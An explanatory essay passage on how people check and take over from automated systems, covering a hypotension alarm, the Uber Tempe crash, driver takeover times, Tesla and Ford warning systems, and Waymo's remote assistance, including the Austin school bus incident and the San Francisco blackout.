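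Testing can show that a model is right 95 percent of the time, but a doctor still has to decide whether it is right about a particular patient. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), argue that an explanation can help if it lets the person verify the answer, even if it doesn't describe how the model works. For example, if software proposes a route through a maze, a line drawn along the route lets anyone confirm that it reaches the exit.

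Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test a related idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard task sufficiently easier to check. Roughly, a check is worth making if:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

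Suppose a model's advice is wrong in one case out of 20, a check reveals 80 percent of the errors, and a doctor considers each error as bad as losing an hour. A check is then worth an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes of the doctor's time, so the doctor would skip one that took five minutes but make one that took 30 seconds. If an error could be life-threatening, even the five-minute check would be worthwhile, but a doctor with a full waiting room might still skip it.

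This can explain why heat maps did so little in the Michigan experiment. A doctor who sees a red patch over a lung still has to read the X-ray and the laboratory results to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who used software to assess how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation marked individual lesions, which let the radiologists detect some errors but did not help them judge how the software had combined the lesions into an overall stage. The radiologists most trusted another type, which resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort. This evidence from interviews is weaker than a measured drop in errors would be.

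Making an answer easier to check has two limits. A box around a suspected tumour takes seconds to check, but if the software misses one, there is no box and the radiologist has to search the whole image as before. Doctors may also skip an easy check. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians only had to look inside the box, yet those shown boxes mostly accepted wrong advice and spent less time considering it. The theory would predict this if they thought errors were rare, but that is when a hospital would use the software.

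### An alarm with a second screen

The Hypotension Prediction Index takes a different approach to explanation. Anaesthetists use it during surgery, when a patient's blood pressure can fall within minutes. A monitor made by Edwards Lifesciences analyses the pressure wave in an artery and calculates the index every 20 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater risk of hypotension, which the software defines as a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. The index uses logistic regression, like the first Epic sepsis model, rather than a deep network, but it is one of the few predictive alarms in medicine that researchers have tested in many randomised trials.

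According to NICE's *Acumen IQ sensor for predicting hypotension risk* (2021), a briefing from the body that advises the health service in England, a warning pops up when the index exceeds 85 in two consecutive updates or reaches 100. The anaesthetist can then open a second screen to investigate the cause. Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, describe its three branches:

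| Possible cause | Measurement on the screen | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is not filling with enough blood | How much the volume pumped per beat varies as the patient breathes | Fluids |
| The heart is contracting weakly | How fast the pressure rises during a beat | Drugs that strengthen the heartbeat |
| The blood vessels are too relaxed | How the pressure changes with the volume pumped | Drugs that narrow the vessels |

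The second screen describes the patient instead of explaining how the software calculated the index. This is more useful to an anaesthetist who has to choose between fluids and a drug. It also leads to a response that the anaesthetist can check. In the protocol of *Impact of clinicians' behavior, an educational intervention with mandated blood pressure*, a study of the index in practice, a value above 1.2 for the last measurement means fluid will probably raise the pressure, and a value below 0.8 means it probably won't. In between, the clinician gives some fluid and sees what happens.

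### What the randomised trials found

The early trials were small and had conflicting results. In a Dutch trial with 60 patients, the median time with hypotension was 8 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. In an American trial with 214 patients, the index made no difference. NICE notes that clinicians in the American trial left more than half of the alerts untreated, and that hypotension fell by 57 percent when they did treat them. This drop doesn't prove that treating every alert would have worked, because clinicians may have treated the alerts they found most convincing. According to Sidiropoulou and colleagues, the researchers attributed the lack of effect to the untreated alerts, short warnings and a complicated treatment plan. Clinicians may not have enough time to work through a second screen with three branches.

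Later evidence suggests that the system does reduce hypotension. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (2025) combined 11 trials, covering 789 patients, and found that hypotension lasted about 16 minutes less with the index. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026) reported a trial in planned caesarean sections. Among the 96 women analysed, those whose doctors used the index had less hypotension and less nausea.

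It is much less clear that patients recover better. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 917 patients at 28 hospitals to treatment guided by the index or to usual care. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1 percent of the first group and 7.0 percent of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Complications of any kind were slightly more common with the index, at 31.9 against 29.7 percent. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the kidneys, since its results are compatible with anything from 46 percent fewer injuries to 49 percent more. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues didn't record how often anaesthetists followed the alerts, so they can't tell whether the predictions, the treatments or the responses fell short. *Year in Review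 2025* describes a trial in lung surgery that found less hypotension with the index but no fewer kidney injuries.

None of these trials isolates the value of the second screen, because they compared usual care with a package of alarm, explanation and treatment plan. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give every anaesthetist the same alarm and only half of them the second screen.

### An index that mostly follows current pressure

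Critics doubt that the index predicts much. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, cite a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the current blood pressure had a correlation of magnitude 0.99. The index passes 85 at about the time the mean pressure falls to 71–73 mmHg. An anaesthetist could get almost the same warning by setting an ordinary pressure alarm at 72 mmHg.

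The likely cause is the choice of training data. The developers defined hypotensive events as pressures below 65 and non-events as pressures above 75, and left out the values in between. A pressure of 72 would therefore have appeared in the data mainly when hypotension was developing, and the model could learn to treat it as a warning. In real surgery, pressure often stays at 72 for a while or recovers.

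*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared alarms based on each measure, using recordings from 91 operations. The anaesthetists had not seen the index. If they had, they might have responded to an alarm by preventing the hypotension it predicted, which would have made a true alarm look false.

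| Alarm | Average warning | True alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index reaches 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure falls below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure falls below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The alarm that waited 40 seconds performed best. When Rellum and colleagues added the same delay to the pressure alarms, the advantage of the index disappeared. They still prefer the popup to current pressure alarms because it gives fewer false alarms. The warning of two and a half minutes is far shorter than the 15 minutes the manufacturer advertises, and an anaesthetist has to spend part of it on the second screen.

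The number on the display can also mislead clinicians. *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (2024), a randomised trial report, describes an index of 85 as an 85 percent likelihood of hypotension within 15 minutes. Michard and colleagues estimate that between one third and two thirds of the alerts are false. An anaesthetist who takes 85 literally may give drugs to a patient who doesn't need them. Some studies found more high blood pressure in patients whose doctors used the index. The intended use in the device's US clearance, as reproduced by Innolitics, excludes treatment decisions based on the index alone.

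If an ordinary alarm at 72 mmHg works about as well, the second screen may be the more valuable part of the product. It could follow either alarm, and it helps explain why the pressure is falling, which a pressure reading alone doesn't show.

### A marker that gives no warning

All these displays give clinicians something to examine, but a surgeon using a navigation system may have no sign that anything is wrong. The injury reports about TruDi, the system for sinus surgery, mostly allege this kind of silent failure. Reuters describes two patients suing in Texas who had strokes after an injury to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. One of them, who had surgery in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a balloon, alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's records, which Reuters could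 not review, the surgeon did not realise how close he was to the artery.

The other lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. The reports to the FDA can't establish whether there is one, and several may concern the same incident. An artery can tear during sinus surgery even when the marker is in the right place. To tell whether the marker was wrong, investigators would need a recording of its position on the screen and independent evidence of the instrument's true position.

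Even with a recording, people may disagree about whether a device made an error. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors with AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with the data display.

According to Acclarent, TruDi's AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Showing this path might make a surgeon more confident without making the marker easier to check. If the system has aligned the patient's head wrongly with the scan, the path and the marker can both be off by the same few millimetres and still match. Touching a known landmark, as the FDA advised, is a better check, but it takes time. A surgeon who trusts the display has little reason to repeat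 it just before the instrument reaches the artery.

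## Can a driver take over in time?

A driver may have two or three seconds to take over, while a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the scan again. In the Uber crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before it.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres per second.

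| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
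| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around it, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking across the road, but no label lasted long enough for the software to predict this from her past positions. Even if the software had labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because the designers had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing away from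 a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring very hard or abrupt braking. The software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. For that case, Uber had programmed the car to sound an alert and slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

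The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the car hit Herzberg and looked up about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### When an alarm would have had to sound

According to the NTSB, a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, which means at least 2.1 seconds before the impact. An alarm would have had to come early enough for the operator to look up, understand the scene and brake by then.

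| Possible alarm | Seconds before impact | Seconds left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| First change of label | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Second change of label | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Volvo's own collision warning, in a simulation | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Start of the braking delay | 1.2 | None |
| The alert that sounded | 0.2 | None |

The same operator had taken over 19 minutes earlier, three seconds after the car alerted her that it was handing over control. If she had responded as quickly to an alarm at the first change of label, she could barely have stopped the car in time. An alarm at the second change would have been too late for her to stop, though a later response could still have slowed the car or given Herzberg time to get clear. Operators might also have learned to ignore such alarms.

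An alarm that monitored the operator would not have depended on the car recognising Herzberg. The operator had looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. A camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

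Automatic braking needed less time than any of these alarms. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Braking 1.4 seconds before the impact avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The car often didn't have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

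The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after more than 70 routine loops of the same route, so it makes no sense to blame the operator first. The investigators' own research review supports much of this argument, finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months before the crash. Even if the operator deserves blame for watching television, Uber's design relied on attention that few people can keep up.

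### How long a takeover takes

The Uber operator was supposed to watch the road, but at Level 3 the driver may look away until a takeover request sounds. Takeover time is usually measured from this request until the driver starts to steer or brake, or switches off the automation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that studies' average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Urgent situations generally made drivers faster, and mentally demanding side tasks made them slower. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

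An average is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9 seconds. The mean is 2.7 seconds, almost the same as in the review, but a request 7 seconds before a collision would come too late for the tenth driver.

Braking also uses up part of the warning. At 30 metres per second, an ordinary motorway speed, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, and it then needs more road to stop. If the obstacle is stationary, the driver has this long to start braking:

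time to start braking = warning time − speed ÷ (2 × braking)

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which the car drove at 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres per second) and issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. With firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, the driver has 7 − 27.8 ÷ (2 × 8), or about 5.3 seconds, to start braking. To give 7 seconds of warning, the car has to detect the obstacle from 194 metres away. If fog cuts that distance to 100 metres, the warning time falls to 3.6 seconds and the driver has 1.9 seconds to start braking, which is less than the average takeover time.

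Drivers may take longer to take over on the road than in the laboratory. Each participant in that experiment took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants received requests 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself, and they saw a countdown. They knew they were there to take over. A car owner might go months without a request and then get one while reading an email.

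Both studies are part of research on adapting takeover requests to the driver. A car that detects that its driver is absorbed in a task could issue the request earlier. This is feasible when the car can predict the takeover well in advance, such as at the end of a motorway. It can't give an earlier warning of a failure that it detects only two seconds beforehand.

### Looking up before understanding

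A driver can look up and grab the wheel before working out what is wrong. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to look at the road and press the switch for manual driving. Deliberate responses, including takeover time, depended mainly on drivers' spare mental capacity. A loud chime may therefore get a driver's eyes back on the road quickly without making the decision about what to do much faster.

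Giving drivers less time to take over can make their responses worse. In a 2013 simulator experiment, *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice. Those with five seconds decided faster, but their responses were generally worse. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, and that many drivers of Level 2 cars take over without any request, so there is no signal from which to measure their response time.

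Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how little a glance at the road can achieve. Both involved Ford cars using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and an alert appears after five seconds of looking away. In San Antonio, Texas, a driver who was using the central screen received such alerts 29 and 8 seconds before his car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the pattern of his gaze in the last five seconds:

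| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Each time the driver glanced at the road, the timer for the next alert reset. Ford's system therefore classed him as attentive, although he had looked at the road for only one of the five seconds. He did not brake or steer.

Laboratory research that the NTSB cites suggests that people are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, and slower to respond to them after looking away. When half of the road scenes in an experiment contained a hazard, people could usually detect it in less than half a second. When only 1 percent did, they missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards after a brief look. In another experiment, people driving a simulator by hand took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds,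 and some of them crashed. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in an average of 1.5 seconds and avoided every collision. A driver who looks up from a screen in a usually reliable car has taken a long glance away from the road and expects little danger.

In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated this position and found that the system classified a driver looking at a phone there as watching the road. The NTSB has asked Ford to change this in new vehicles. It recommends that the system add up short distractions over time, distinguish the road from a phone in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road.

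### Reasons and instructions

A takeover request could include an explanation as well as a chime. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) proposes giving drivers exactly the information they need to take over and drive safely, such as which vehicle to check first. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the car relies on perception to work out which objects matter, and it may have issued the request because its perception failed.

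*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested how drivers respond to being told what the car is doing or why. In the experiment, 64 people drove a simulator that braked automatically. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard neither. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred the reason, and it led to better driving. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. Because the car braked by itself, the experiment did not test whether a reason helps a driver who has to take over.

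A spoken explanation also takes time. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes roughly a second, or 30 metres at motorway speed. A 12-word sentence takes nearly five seconds, or about 140 metres, so it makes sense to give the instruction first, such as "Brake", and most of the reason later. A driver with 30 seconds' notice of roadworks has time to hear both.

### Showing the driver the car's uncertainty

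A car could show continuously how well it is performing, instead of alerting the driver only in an emergency. Designers have tried percentages, bar graphs and gauges, according to *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), which ran its own experiment on pedestrians but summarises earlier work with drivers. Uncertainty displays can help people trust a system to the right degree, but they can also add to a driver's mental workload. When the display showed low confidence, drivers trusted the car less and found the system less usable.

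The drop in trust may be useful. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use a simulated automated car in snow. Only one of two groups saw a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself. Drivers with the display trusted the car less and, on average, took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

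The display seems to have helped drivers judge when they could look away, which is encouraging. But snow usually reduces visibility gradually, which gives drivers time to notice a falling gauge. The benefit also depends on the car's estimate being right. If the network misses a pedestrian and the gauge stays high, a driver who looks away because of it is in more danger. In Tempe, a gauge based on changing labels might have fallen in time, but the operator would have had to look at it to notice.

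### Warnings that come too late

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla drivers get enough warning when the cameras' view is poor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras. Its monitor, which Tesla calls a degradation detection system, is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

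Tesla has updated the monitor, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA (2026) has concerns about both versions. In March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). The agency will assess whether the system can "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond" (quoted in The Truth About Cars, *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*).

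*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, repeats a report that NHTSA has also asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. False alarms annoy drivers less when they are quieter, but a driver looking at the scenery or a phone will probably miss a silent yellow icon. The seconds left to react are especially valuable in poor visibility.

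### Human rescue or fallback

These results support designing cars so that they never depend on a person to intervene within a few seconds. Drivers vary too much in how fast they respond, and they are least prepared when the automation has worked well for months. On this view, the car should brake or switch to a fallback without needing the driver's help. Uber moved in this direction after the crash by removing the one-second delay, keeping Volvo's emergency braking on, and changing the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked soon enough to avoid her.

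The main objection is that a fallback can be dangerous too. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the Fords hit cars stopped in motorway lanes, and all three people who died were drivers of the stopped cars. Shortly before each crash, another driver swerved around the same obstacle, and the driver in Philadelphia lost control and hit the barriers. An automated car that stops in a live lane creates the same hazard. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two cars that had stopped on freeways before the impacts. Sudden braking for a false alarm can also cause a rear-end collision. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

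A car can often combine the two approaches by alerting the driver first and stopping only if there is no response. As an invented example, suppose that cars alert their drivers 1,000 times and 50 drivers respond too late. If a fifth of these late responses end in a crash, relying on drivers alone causes 10 crashes. If the cars instead stop in their lane every time, and another vehicle hits one stopped car in 200, there are 5 crashes. If they stop only when the driver doesn't respond in time, the expected number is 0.25. This example leaves out drivers who take over in time but do the wrong thing. It also assumes that the car has time to wait for a response and then stop safely. With two seconds left, it should start braking while it sounds the alarm.

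The best argument for keeping a human involved is that a driver can notice a silent failure. A fallback starts only after the car has detected a problem, and in Tempe that happened 1.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, without any help from the software. But a driver can help in this way only while watching the road, so a Level 2 car needs both a reliable check on the driver's attention and emergency braking that works without the driver.

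Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but the car has to find the shoulder and check that it is clear. A car that relies only on cameras may be unable to do this when glare or dust blinds them. It would need another working sensor, or a record of the road from before the cameras failed, to get out of the traffic. A driverless car may also need a remote worker to help it move on after it stops.

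## What happens when a car asks a remote worker for help?

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so when its software can't settle a question, it can ask a remote worker, who may be in another country. The car can usually slow down or stop before it needs the answer, so the worker has more time than a driver who must take over within seconds. But in Austin, Texas, a worker gave a wrong answer, and a car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. In San Francisco, hundreds of cars needed help during the same few hours, and many answers came late.

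### Questions, answers and suggested paths

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how its cars get help:

1. The software meets an ambiguous scene, such as traffic cones that might close either of two lanes.
2. It sends a question to a remote worker, for example which lane the cones close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.
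3. The worker answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path.
4. The software compares the advice with its latest sensor data, then follows or rejects it.

The software usually keeps control of the steering and brakes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and most replied that these workers only advise. As a last resort, Tesla's workers can also drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that if one of Aurora's driverless trucks got no answer, it would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

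According to Waymo's letter to Markey, about 70 workers are on duty at any time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 per worker. Each request goes to a free worker certified for that type of question, and the answer takes seconds on average. The workers do not watch the cars, so they first see the street when a question arrives, whereas Steve Bales had followed a single spacecraft all the way down. Waymo evaluates its workers on accuracy and speed.

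### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The Austin incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs it from video. A school bus heading west had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has no central divider, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

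An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane next to the Waymo car. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

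The software had stopped correctly and moved off only after the remote worker gave it false information. The human introduced the error here, though the usual hope is that a human will catch the machine's errors. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No". The worker may have misread the video or the question, or seen other cars passing and assumed the signals were off.

### What the question left out

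The question was a much better alarm than a confidence score. It named the object and the feature to check, and a glance at clear video should have been enough to answer it. But the wording omitted several things that the worker needed:

- **The consequence.** The worker had to know or guess that "No" would let the car drive past the bus. The question sounds like a request to label a picture.
- **The source of the doubt.** "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The software may have been sure of one of these and unsure of the other.
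- **The cost of waiting.** The car had already stopped, and another half minute would have done little harm. Nothing in the question told the worker to take that time.

A clearer message might be "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out? If you answer no, the car will pass the bus." The worker should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which would keep the car where it was. The worker's screen may have shown more than the sentence the NTSB quotes, and nobody has tested whether different wording would have changed the answer.

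The software also gave the answer too much weight. Suppose that passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. By the rule used earlier for braking, the car should move only if the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1 percent. Suppose also that workers answer this question wrongly once in 100 times. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the signals are on after the worker says "No":

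| Software's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

With these invented figures, one "No" is enough only if the software had already estimated that the signals were probably off. If it had estimated a 90 percent chance that they were on, the car should have sent the question to a second worker or stayed put until the bus moved. Two workers watching the same video might make the same mistake, so the figures in the last column are optimistic.

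Waymo says its software can reject advice, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Sensors can detect a cyclist, but they are less help against a wrong answer about whether a bus has its signals on, because the software asked that question when it was unsure of its own reading of the scene. If the lane ahead was clear, a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong with driving on. This probably explains why the car followed the answer, but neither Waymo nor the NTSB has confirmed it.

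### A recall for a different fault

Waymo cars had already been passing stopped school buses for months, at least partly for another reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. A car would stop for a school bus, wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus or another vehicle with priority, and move off to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

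The recall report mentions no question to a remote worker, so these failures appear to have been silent. The update's main change was to stop cars from prioritizing "don't block other vehicles" over "stay stopped for a school bus". That change seems unlikely to protect against a worker's wrong answer in January.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites 19 incidents that the district documented and asks whether the company would comply with the request. In one of the 19, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

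Waymo kept operating. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, but the district reported five more incidents after it. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Human drivers break the rule too, as five did on East Oltorf Street.

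On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the recall update. NHTSA will look for their causes and has not yet found that the update was inadequate. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

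Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents came between November and March. But schools have been on holiday for part of the time since then, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, whereas in Atlanta an incident could be reported only if somebody saw it.

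### More questions than workers

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the Austin incident, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

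The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in Waymo's data. City officials counted only stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo says just over 800 of its cars entered the area, so some stalled more than once, though some accounts described the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

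Staffing for this is difficult because the requests have a common cause. The average number of workers busy at any moment is:

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. These requests keep about 8 workers busy (1,000 × 0.5 minutes ÷ 60 minutes). If a blackout multiplies the requests by 20, the company needs about 167 workers.

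On an ordinary day, cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly placed cone or a delivery van, so the requests are spread over the hour. The number in progress then typically varies by about 2.9, the square root of its average. Seventeen workers is three times that amount above the average, so a company with that many would rarely keep a car waiting.

In the blackout, those 17 workers could answer 17 × 120 = 2,040 requests an hour, or about two per car. Each car would drive for three minutes, reach another dark signal and then wait about 26 minutes for an answer. At any moment, about 900 of the 1,000 cars would be standing still. This is a worst case, because some cars would work out what to do on their own while they waited.

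A bigger fleet can run with proportionally fewer spare workers on normal days, which leaves it with less slack when every car has the same problem. With 10,000 cars, about 83 workers would be busy on average, and 111 would cover ordinary peaks. That is a third more than the average, whereas the small fleet needed twice its average. According to a headline in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars.

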